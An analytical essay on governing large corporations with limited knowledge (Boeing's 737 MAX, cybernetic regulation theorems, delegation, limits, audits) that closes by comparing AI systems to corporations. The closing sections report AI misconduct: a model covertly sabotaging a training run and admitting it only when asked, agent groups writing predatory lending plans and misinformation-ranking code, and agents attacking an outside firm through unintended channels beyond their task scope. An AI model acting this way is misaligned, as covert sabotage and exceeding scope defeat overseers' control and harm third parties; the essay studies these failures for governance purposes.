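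This arrangement was in place when Boeing designed the 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time, and made it much more powerful late in the design. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after the sensor gave a false reading and the software repeatedly forced the nose down. In October 2019 a panel of aviation authorities from several countries concluded that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of what the software did.

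A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this, and none of them told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents in that role had seen possible undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training airline pilots need.

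An employee who exercises the regulator's delegated authority still has the company's incentives, so he is worse placed than a bank examiner to report bad news, though he understands the product far better. The FAA could never hire enough engineers to do without delegation, and flying became much safer during the decades when it relied on manufacturers' staff. These facts support delegating the detailed work more than they support letting the company control what the regulator hears about it.

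A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts for it and better protects those employees against interference. In 2019 the FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for newly built 737 MAX aircraft, and used its own inspectors for each one. In September 2025 it returned some of this work to Boeing, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA could compare the defects found in its own weeks with those found in Boeing's to see whether Boeing's inspectors are more lenient.

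## Ways of governing a firm without understanding all of it

The Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's growth for seven years without working out how to repair the bank, and the bank improved. That counts against premise 4, the claim that governing well requires understanding, though one bank can't settle the matter. The best theoretical support for premise 4 comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. Two of its results seem to imply that a controller must either be about as complicated as the thing it controls or have a model of it.

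### Requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby treated regulation as a game. Something goes wrong, the regulator chooses a response, and the two together determine the outcome. Suppose a head office can face 64 kinds of trouble and has eight responses, and each response leads to a different outcome for each kind of trouble. Each response can then produce a particular outcome for only one kind of trouble, so at most eight of the 64 can end the same way, and there must be at least eight different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least 56 kinds of trouble end badly, whichever responses the head office chooses.

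In general, the number of possible outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. A head office can lower the minimum by adding responses or by facing fewer disturbances. With 64 kinds of trouble, sixteen responses give a minimum of four outcomes and 64 responses give a minimum of one. With sixteen kinds of trouble, eight responses give a minimum of two. Firms add responses by hiring managers who each handle some of the troubles, and they reduce disturbances by standardising work or refusing awkward business. They may discover that troubles they had counted separately always occur together, which Ashby considered a regulator's only hope when it cannot add responses. He also mentioned lowering the standard for an acceptable outcome, which he called somewhat trivial. JPMorgan Chase's managers did this when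 they raised the risk limits that the London portfolio kept breaking.

Ashby thought that the variety of disturbances, rather than size itself, makes a system hard to regulate. Variety tends to grow with size but need not. By this reasoning, a chain of 5,000 identical coffee shops should be easier to govern than fifty unrelated businesses with the same number of staff. The study of American banking groups fits this, because diversified groups had more losses even after adjusting for size.

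The law assumes that one response never produces the same outcome for two different troubles, but real responses often do. An emergency stop halts a machine whether the cause was a loose bolt or a trapped sleeve. Ashby extended the law to cases where each response gives the same outcome for *k* kinds of trouble. The minimum number of different outcomes is then the number of troubles divided by the product of *k* and the number of responses. With 64 troubles, eight responses and *k* = 8, the minimum is one. A regulator can therefore manage with few responses if they work whatever the cause.

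Ashby wrote that anyone facing a very large system "must give up any ambition to know the whole system" and look for partial knowledge that is complete in itself. In his example, someone who knows only that odd times odd is odd, and that every other combination is even, can tell whether any product is odd or even without being able to multiply.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) seems to go further. If the title is right, a board that governs its company well must contain a model of the company, which would nearly prove premise 4.

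Their theorem is narrower than that. In their set-up, the system is in some state, the regulator acts, and the state and action together determine the outcome. The best regulator is the one that makes the outcome most predictable, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes does A and sometimes B, with different results. Always choosing the action whose result is at least as common overall as the other would make outcomes more predictable, so this regulator is not the best. If A and B lead to the same result, mixing them doesn't change the outcome, and Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators do one definite thing in each state.

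That is a weak sense of "model". *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* points out that a regulator can satisfy it by doing the same thing in every state. The article also repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as good because the result is predictable. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought the 1970 paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Building a model usually means using available information to reconstruct something you cannot see. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct.

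Conant and Ashby also distinguished between responding to a cause before it does harm and responding to the error it produces, a distinction that matters more for companies than their theorem does. A cow in a freezing wind starts producing heat when her skin feels the cold, before her blood cools. Without that warning, her brain would respond only after her blood had cooled. They considered the second method inferior because an error has to occur before correction begins, but it needs much less information. An ordinary thermostat uses the second method, reacting to the room's temperature whether the cause is a cold night or an open window. Boards and regulators mostly use it too. Premise 4 is probably true if it means that nobody can prevent every failure without understanding its causes, but the thermostat is a counterexample if it means that nobody can notice and correct failures without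 that understanding.

Some regulators do need a model. Wentworth proved a modified theorem about a regulator that receives information in two batches and learns only from the second which of many problems it has to solve. If the regulator stores as little as possible and the possible problems are varied enough, what it keeps from the first batch is an estimate of how likely each state of the system is. A chief executive who must be ready for any crisis resembles this regulator, but an official who enforces one cap on total assets does not. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved another replacement theorem, which shows that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They accept that those beliefs may be trivial, so their theorem gives premise 4 little support.

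The people who govern large firms have at least five devices for doing so with limited knowledge.

| Device | What its user must know | What it controls | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate divisions | A few results for each | Each division's money and leaders | Trouble crosses between divisions |
| Local decisions | What price or rule to give staff | The terms on which staff decide | Staff use their knowledge against the firm |
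| Hard limits | One total, honestly measured | The size of a loss | Staff distort the total, or managers raise the limit |
| Independent checks | A sample, or one person's report | Whether bad news gets out | The checker depends on those he checks |
| Replacing, stopping or selling | That results are unacceptable | Who runs a business, and whether it continues | The decision comes too late |

### Dividing the firm

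In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) explained why an observer can often ignore most of what happens inside a complex system. He imagined a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and each cubicle has a thermometer. At first the temperature varies throughout the building. A few hours later, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough, so a building with ten rooms of eight cubicles each needs ten readings instead of eighty.

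Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate. He thought departments in an organisation were like the rooms, because employees deal mostly with a few colleagues.

General Motors had organised itself in this way in the 1920s. Alfred Sloan, who ran the company, let divisions such as Chevrolet and Cadillac manage their own business and compared the return each earned on its capital. Head office could move money between divisions or replace their managers without knowing how to build a gearbox. Divisions had to report fewer details to head office, so less information could be lost.

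Division also limits the damage from a failure. Simon described two watchmakers who made watches of 1,000 parts each, and whose unfinished work fell apart whenever they stopped to answer the telephone. Tempus assembled each watch in one go, while Hora built stable units of ten parts and then joined them, so an interruption undid only the unit he was working on. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Similarly, a company whose parts can stand alone can lose or sell one without rebuilding the rest.

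The single thermometer works because heat has had time to spread through the room, so it could miss a fire that had just started in one cubicle. *Simon on complexity* (2013) also lists non-linear effects as a problem for Simon's view. When effects are non-linear, a weak link between two parts can carry a large shock.

The American insurer AIG had over 100,000 employees in 2008, of whom about 400 worked in a unit called Financial Products. The unit had sold other firms protection against losses on mortgage investments, and the parent company had guaranteed the unit's debts. When those investments lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, the unit had to hand over more cash than the group could raise, and the government rescued AIG. The guarantee had tied the whole group to a unit that was separate on the organisation chart. Anyone who governs by division therefore has to know what connects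 the divisions, such as guarantees, shared funding and shared computer systems. This takes much less knowledge than understanding how each division works, but the connections are easy to miss.

### Leaving decisions to the person on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued against central planning on the grounds that some important knowledge can never reach the centre. He had in mind facts such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, which only someone nearby knows and which may soon change. Statistics cannot carry this knowledge because they lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

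He thought this solved only part of the problem, because the man on the spot also needs to know how his decision fits with everyone else's, which he can learn from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Hayek was writing about whole economies, but firms can use the same method internally. A bank can charge its trading desks 10 per cent a year for the capital they use. A position that ties up $50 million then has to earn at least $5 million a year, and the trader will drop it if it earns less. Head office has to set the charge sensibly but does not have to judge each trade.

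The analogy doesn't hold for losses. Hayek's shipper, who earns his living by using space on half-empty ships, bears the losses from his own mistakes, while an employee who gambles with the firm's money may lose only his bonus. As the people on the spot, the London traders knew more about their portfolio than anyone else, which is why they could hide its losses. Delegation is safest where a bad decision soon becomes visible or the person who made it bears the loss.

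### Limits that hold whatever the cause

Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, financed with $92 of borrowed money and $8 from its shareholders. It can lose $8 before its creditors lose anything, whether the cause is a recession, a fraud or a typing error. Capital requirements are meant to provide this protection. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this kind of absorption buffering, and adds it to Ashby's law as a way to reduce the variety a regulator has to match. Similarly, if a trader's position in a company's bonds is capped at $10 million, he cannot lose more than $10 million on them, even if nobody has checked his reasoning.

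A simple limit is easy to check but ignores differences between the things it covers. If a bank must hold $5 of capital against every $100 of assets, it has a reason to prefer risky loans to safe government bonds, because the loans pay more and need no extra capital. Regulators therefore also weight assets by risk, but the bank itself often estimates that risk. JPMorgan Chase's London office and Citigroup both understated their risks. American regulators apply both kinds of requirement to large banks, so that the simple one still applies when the risk estimates are wrong.

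A limit must also be hard to change for the people it restrains. The London portfolio's limits failed because managers could ignore or raise them. Even a strict limit covers only what somebody thought to measure. Wells Fargo's capital requirements did not stop its staff from opening accounts customers did not want.

### Checks that do not rely on the people being checked

If 1 per cent of a firm's records are faulty, an auditor who picks 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This is true whether the firm has a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. It is a strong point against the sceptic, because it shows that some facts about a giant firm are no harder to learn than the same facts about a small one.

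Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one record in 100,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 has a 0.3 per cent chance of including one. A trader who hides a loss may likewise be one employee among thousands. Whistleblowers are more useful because they already know where to look. An employee reported concerns about Citigroup's risk-weighted assets, for example. American law encourages such reports by letting the SEC pay an informant 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in a large case.

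These checks fail when they depend on the people they are meant to catch. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a colleague. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were also afraid to report pressure. A report is useful only if it reaches someone who does not answer to the person it accuses. This is one reason the kind of reporting system the Caremark duty requires may still miss the worst cases. Whoever receives the reports must also know enough about the business to separate serious warnings from grievances.

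### Replacing leaders, stopping an activity, selling a business

Directors can dismiss a chief executive once they know that her results or conduct are unacceptable, even if they don't know what she should have done instead. Not knowing is a bigger problem when they choose her successor, because they have to judge which candidate can find out what went wrong.

Ordering people to stop takes even less knowledge, but it works only if the harm ends when they stop. Wells Fargo's staff could stop opening unwanted accounts within a day. When Ina Drew ordered the London traders to stop trading, they still held a portfolio that went on losing money. A limit on the portfolio's size would have been more useful than the power to halt trading.

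Selling a business requires a buyer who understands it and a business that can survive on its own, which depends on how the firm was structured beforehand. Regulators who might force a bank to sell businesses face the same limits. The threat of using these powers can improve managers' behaviour even if nobody carries it out, unless managers think that carrying it out would do too much harm. Few would believe a threat to close a bank that handles much of a country's payments, for example.

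### Better management in Indian textile mills

All five devices assume that managers who have the right information will do something useful with it. The best test of this is a randomised trial in India, which covered 28 cotton-weaving plants in 17 firms (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, *Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2018). Consultants first spent about 15 days over a month at each plant, measuring its performance and recommending changes. They then returned for four months to the plants of 11 randomly chosen firms to help carry out the recommendations (J-PAL, *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*). Workers in those plants tidied the factory floor, recorded defects by type and analysed the records every day, and managers introduced performance bonuses.

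*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) found that the management changes raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year, and that within three years the firms had opened more plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab's database of trials, defects fell by about a third and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consultants said the work would have cost about $250,000 at commercial rates, which the extra profit would have covered in about nine months.

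The main reason firms had not done this before was a lack of information. Many owners had never heard of the practices or did not appreciate their value. But measurement alone was not enough. The control plants also received the diagnosis, yet they typically did not adopt daily quality meetings or define who was responsible for what. Regular reports on stamping were likewise not enough for Boeing's directors. Bloom and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that better information also let owners delegate more to middle managers, which suggests that measurement and local discretion can support each other.

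When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were a shortage of directors' time and turnover among managers, so a firm can lose what it has learned about governing itself when a few people leave.

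The trial covered only seventeen firms, each with at most several hundred employees, so it cannot show that anyone can govern a bank with 300,000. The firms also started from a low base. Still, the trial is evidence against the view that managers only appear to steer their firms, because the factories produced better cloth after the owners changed what staff recorded and who met to discuss it.

### What the simplifications throw away

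Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who developed Ashby's ideas in books such as *Brain of the Firm* (1972), accepted that managers must discard most of what happens below them. He worried that they build their filters around the troubles they already know, and so are likely to miss the first signs of a new one. The economist Dan Davies, a former Bank of England regulator, applies this to modern companies in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He argues that a company that judges everything by shareholders' returns has discarded most of what it could learn from its customers and staff. Heavy debt makes this worse, because managers who must meet the interest payments can respond to little else.

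Davies also argues that simplified systems leave nobody answerable. He calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" if decisions follow a rule and the people they harm cannot reach anyone with the power to change them. For example, staff of the airline KLM killed about 440 squirrels in a shredder at Amsterdam's airport in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right papers. The staff were following a procedure designed by people who had not considered that a shipment might contain healthy squirrels. People in large companies have many similar excuses. A branch manager can blame the sales goal, and the executive who set it can say that she never told anyone to cheat.

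This is the most serious challenge to governing without full understanding, because it concerns the devices themselves. A division's profit, a price, a limit and a sample are all useful because they leave things out. But Beer and Davies argue mainly from theory and cases, and they did not measure how often simple reporting misses a failure that fuller reporting would have caught. Fuller reporting also fails, for example when directors have four hours to read 600 pages. It seems more useful to ask how managers can tell when they are leaving out the wrong things.

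Ashby's work suggests one sign that a board's categories are too coarse. If an observer lumps together states of a machine that behave differently, the machine will look unpredictable until he makes finer distinctions. A board that is repeatedly surprised by a business it has classed as safe should therefore suspect its categories before it blames bad luck.

Beer proposed an alarm that skips levels. Between 1971 and 1973 he worked for Chile's government on Project Cybersyn, in which nationalised factories sent figures to a computer in Santiago by telex. Software looked for unusual changes, and if a factory didn't correct one within a set time, the alert went to the level above. Nobody at that level had to understand the factory, only the normal range of its figures. The military coup of 1973 ended the project before it had a fair test. Its obvious weakness was that the factories supplied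 the figures themselves.

The problem of blame has a legal remedy, at least in banking. Since 2016 British banks have had to name a senior manager as responsible for each main part of the business, and regulators can fine that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure the system's supplier was ready. It did not expect him to have found the faults in the software himself.

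## How far an AI system resembles a corporation

British regulators could fine Carlos Abarca over TSB's failed computer migration because he was a person with money and a reputation to lose. An AI system has neither, yet many writers think governing one is much the same problem as governing a corporation. Corporations and AI systems can both do things that no single person can, and both may pursue aims that differ from those of the people they are meant to serve. If the resemblance is close, the record of corporate governance is a guide to governing AI, but otherwise it may mislead.

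### Who makes the comparison, and why

Some legal scholars use the comparison to borrow solutions. Weitzel argued in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* (2024) that AI researchers and corporate lawyers are working on the same problem under different names. AI researchers speak of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its users, or society, want. Corporate lawyers discuss the users' side as "agency costs" and society's side as "corporate purpose". Weitzel applied one idea from corporate theory, a structure with several tiers of governance, to AI systems. He reports that it gave better control and performance than a single AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as sending emails or running code.

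Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, asked whether the fields of corporate governance and AI could help each other. He was responding to the turmoil at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and quickly took him back to stop him leaving for Microsoft with key staff, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss each other's work. Hinks (2023), in *Avoiding AI catastrophe is ‘beyond corporate governance’*, reports Tallarita's conclusion that corporate governance cannot handle catastrophic risks from AI and that governments will have to. Tallarita is concerned with the companies that make AI. Governing a corporation and governing an AI system are parallel problems, and they are also linked, because anyone who wants to govern an AI system has to govern its maker too.

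In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023), the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly criticizes corporations using the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of them as "slow AIs". He argues that society has told corporations to raise profits above all else, and that executives fail to restrain them because stock options reward executives for raising profits too. He wants developers to train models to balance several goals, and governments to register powerful models and require regular disclosures and audits.

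O'Reilly's picture of the corporation as a machine that maximises profit too well fits a drug company that pushes opioids better than it fits most of the failures in the earlier sections. When the London traders hid their losses, part of the firm was protecting itself at the expense of the whole, which is nearly the opposite problem.

Other people find the comparison reassuring. Corporations have long been more capable than any individual, and people have mostly grown richer alongside them, so perhaps law and competition can manage capable AI systems too. That argument works only if corporations are capable in the same way that an advanced AI system might be.

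### What a corporation can do that a person cannot

According to *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, firms far surpass individuals only on work that many people can do at once. Boeing can design a better airliner than any of its engineers could alone. But in a 2010 tournament of the board game Go, a company the size of Microsoft could have done little better than hire the strongest player it could find. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a crowd of opponents who chose their moves together.

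A rough calculation shows why adding people helps so little with this kind of work. Suppose that people's ideas for a strategy have an average quality of 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and that a firm asks many people and uses the best idea. The best idea averages about 115 with ten people, 125 with a hundred and 132 with a thousand. Even these gains are overestimates, since the calculation assumes that people think independently and that managers always recognise the best idea.

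AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, makes the same point with a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system could surpass people by thinking faster, combining many minds, or thinking better. Corporations come closest to combining many minds, but ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have invented general relativity.

This is a good answer to the claim that we already live with superintelligences and have nothing new to fear. But it is not as reassuring as it seems about less advanced systems. Managers at Wells Fargo kept the directors poorly informed without having to outthink them. Firms therefore show that a system can escape proper supervision for years without being cleverer than its supervisors.

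### Six differences that affect governing

Speed makes an AI system harder to govern than a firm. Arbital points out that a corporation cannot think faster than its staff, and that it operates among governments, rivals and trading partners whose people think just as fast. Suppose an AI agent works ten times as fast as an employee and never stops. An employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the agent does 42 weeks' work in one. In the seven weeks between two typical board meetings, it would do about six years' work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law professor's study of the agency problem, adds that relying on people to check every step would defeat the purpose of using such a system. A developer can partly offset the agent's speed by making it wait for approval before an important step, whereas a regulator cannot freeze a bank for two weeks to read its files.

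A developer can run a thousand copies of a model, but a firm cannot hire its best engineer a thousand times. Copying makes faults easier to fix, because a repair that works on one copy works on all of them, whereas Wells Fargo had to deal with its sales staff one by one. But copies are poor checks on each other because they tend to share blind spots, as the three people who approved the Revlon payment did.

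The parts of a firm often don't share a common aim, which wastes effort but also protects outsiders. For example, an executive may turn down a profitable crime because she would be the one to go to prison. Arbital contrasts this with an advanced AI that could run perfectly cooperative copies of itself, so that no faction inside it would object if it had a bad aim. On the other hand, an agent that doesn't want money or an easier life lacks the usual reason for cheating its employer. Kolt thinks the trouble with AI agents is often a lack of competence rather than loyalty, though he notes growing evidence that some pursue aims of their own. For now, copies of a model cooperate only as well as their instructions and training allow. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes how developers often coordinate agents by fixing each one's role in advance.

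Staff who refuse orders or report wrongdoing are one of the best protections against a bad firm. Arbital observes that even tobacco companies consist of people who would balk at some orders. AI models can refuse too, and training has an advantage over hiring because a developer who teaches a model to refuse something teaches every copy. But if the training misses a case, every copy may miss it. Models also do not always object openly. In a test scenario set in an AI laboratory, described on Anthropic's alignment blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro quietly replaced part of the input to a training run with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models interfered without permission but disclosed it. An employee who secretly spoils work she disapproves of is a worse safeguard than one who reports it to a regulator, even if her motives are good.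 On balance, these problems make AI systems harder to govern than corporations, at least until refusals are more dependable and someone outside the system receives the reports.

AI systems are also harder to govern through legal liability. Kolt explains that fines and prison cannot deter a system that does not value money or freedom. Giving the system its own money to lose would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. The system could be switched off instead, but that may be expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable system might resist. The law can also punish the people who make or deploy the system, much as it punishes a bank's managers because the bank itself cannot go to prison. But a bank's managers work inside the bank, while responsibility for an AI system may be split between its developer and a customer. The developer may blame the customer's instructions,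 and the customer may blame the developer's model.

Being able to inspect, replay and test an AI system is a large advantage in governing it, as So's comparison of models with and without a profit instruction showed. *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment*, an online essay, proposes testing alignment methods on companies. It compares an employee who destroys documentation to make himself irreplaceable with a part of an AI system that has acquired aims of its own. A method that keeps such parts loyal should work on employees too, or there should be a clear reason why it doesn't. One reader replied that there is often such a reason, because many methods assume that the overseer can monitor the AI's internal thoughts or copy it, and no employer can do either to staff. The reply is right about those methods, which depend on access that overseers have to AI systems but not to firms.

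### An experiment with AI organisations

An AI system most resembles a corporation when its agents work in a group organised like a firm. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how such groups and single agents running the same model handle the same tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

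Researchers built an AI consultancy and an AI software team. In the consultancy, agents played managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other, and one of them wrote a proposal for the client. The ten client requests were based on cases that ten US agencies had brought against real companies or people. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent and mentions that its most profitable borrowers include poorer households and some minority communities. That request was based on the case against Countrywide, a mortgage lender that paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending.

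In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coders, who approved each other's code. One task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

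The researchers scored every result from 0 to 1 for business success and for ethics. In the software tasks they measured both directly, for example by cost per patient and the share of sepsis cases missed. In the consultancy tasks, seven AI models graded the proposals. They judged business success by the criteria of consulting competitions, and ethics by criteria adapted from Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. "Ethics" in the consultancy tasks therefore means keeping to the developer's own standard. The researchers ran each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times.

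The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News articles | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

On every kind of task, groups of Opus 4.1 agents achieved better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically. Shen and colleagues give the scores for the bank's request in a shorter summary of the work. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, because it refused to target vulnerable borrowers and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. The group scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. Its proposal identified customers in low-income postal districts, offered them loans designed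 for repeated refinancing, and included a plan for documenting all this in case regulators asked.

Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and groups. A refusal earned full marks, and single agents refused more often. But on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents scored 2.92 points higher with refusals included and 2.27 points higher without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote each one also scored single agents higher, at 0.72 on average against 0.38 for groups. That gap is clear but smaller than the AI graders' (0.85 and 0.42). Each of these proposals had only one human rater, recruited online.

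The consultancy's business scores deserve less trust. The graders were told to reward aggressive timetables and to mark down a proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. A consultant who declined to exploit poor borrowers could hardly score well, so the business scores partly measure willingness to act unethically. In the software tasks, where the researchers measured the results directly, the groups' business advantage was much smaller.

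### How the groups went wrong

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out what had happened. A manager agent split each task, and ethical limits tended to disappear when it did not write them into the smaller tasks. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did the work without objecting. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected, then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal heard mostly from those who had gone along. Wells Fargo's regional executives had a similar experience.

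In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the project's documentation that the system should minimise misinformation, but another agent wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top. False stories made up 88 per cent of the group's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent of the single agent's. Both exceeded the task's limit of 5 per cent. The group's recommendations drew 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The researchers count this as misalignment, but the code looks more like a mistake than a choice. The Revlon payment went wrong in a similar way.

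Code reviews did not help much. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without comparing it with their own work. In another run, an agent that had itself written a more balanced method approved a colleague's plan that favoured misinformation. The researchers suggest that each agent assumed somebody else was responsible for such problems. They also report, without giving figures, that simple reviews failed to close the gap.

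The researchers generated 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and with flat, hierarchical and other structures. Size and structure made little difference, but the proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics did matter. Adding even a few of them lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in business.

The results depended heavily on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and the sepsis task, and so did the business advantage. On the news task, Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in a group, but the group remained just as far behind the single agent. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models mostly did not. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a group, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send its emails in the right format. An earlier abstract was titled *AI Organizations Are More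 Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the change from "are" to "can be" is a fair correction.

Two more limits make it harder to generalise from these results to other AI organisations. The researchers chose tasks that reward wrongdoing, so the results don't show how often a group would do wrong in ordinary work. All the models are also much less capable than the best available at the end of 2026.

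### Other experiments

*Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes a similar pattern in a separate simulation. Each agent behaved reasonably in its role, but the organisation's records drifted from the truth. This did not happen when a single agent went through the same scenario. The post attributes the drift to agents that kept to their own version of events and would not look beyond their job descriptions, and suggests giving one agent the job of keeping track of the facts.

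Groups can also change their members' opinions. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that conformity could push a whole simulated population of agents into a stable position opposite to the one its members took by default. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects did not grow steadily with the size of the group. A test on five agents may therefore be a poor guide to how fifty would behave.

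*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that teams of models that organise themselves, unlike human teams, perform worse than their best member. That counts against the idea that groups of agents are generally more effective. Weitzel's tiered structure, however, improved both control and performance. The two findings are compatible if a group does better when somebody designs its structure. Weitzel designed his for control, while Shen's consultancy had no tier whose job was to stop a bad proposal.

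*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses several of these studies to argue that alignment does not carry over from the parts to the whole. Großmann concedes that the studies define alignment differently and that none of them shows that its agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The evidence therefore supports the claim that testing agents one at a time is not enough, but not the claim that well-behaved agents will usually form badly behaved groups.

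### What developers report

Developers who run teams of agents describe many of the same problems. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) warns that current institutions assume oversight at human speed, and that agents may come to deal with each other more often than people do. In one of the experiments, reported in *When AI Agents Clash*, Anthropic's researchers gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions for the same software project. The article describes how agents in shared spaces can slide into sabotage and escalation. The three agents were copies of one company's model, which is evidence against assuming that copies will automatically cooperate. Großmann quotes Anthropic: "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level."

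The most serious case happened outside any test. At a security conference in August 2026, OpenAI's researchers described how a group of the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents coordinated through channels that nobody had intended them to use. One reasoned that it should continue because its "peers" were doing it, although it had already noted, Großmann reports, that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task. Bank examiners would recognize this behavior from employees who know that a practice is wrong but continue because everyone else does.

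Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest arrangement that could work, and warns that some teams choose a structure because it sounds sophisticated. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes the company's own staff setting the strategy and Claude carrying it out. A board and its executives divide their work in roughly the same way, so the staff have the same difficulty as a board in finding out what happened below them. Anthropic sells these systems, so its reports of their faults are more credible than its praise for them.

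### Which parts of the comparison carry weight

Studies of real firms rarely show whether a failure came from greed or from the way the firm divided its work, because both are always present. Experiments with AI agents come closer to separating the two. No agent in Shen's consultancy had a bonus, a career or a frightening boss, yet agents lost sight of the ethical limits and cut off the colleagues who raised them. The separation isn't perfect, because training a model to complete its tasks may act as a mild incentive. Still, the result suggests that dividing work among specialists can produce some of the failures that people usually blame on bad motives. This part of the comparison holds best for groups of agents, because a single model that handles a whole task has fewer points at which a warning can be lost.

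Long experience with large corporations is poor evidence that a highly capable AI system would be safe. People have been able to live with corporations partly because corporations are slow, depend on staff who may refuse orders, have managers who fear prosecution, and face governments and rivals as capable as themselves. A highly capable AI system might have none of these restraints.

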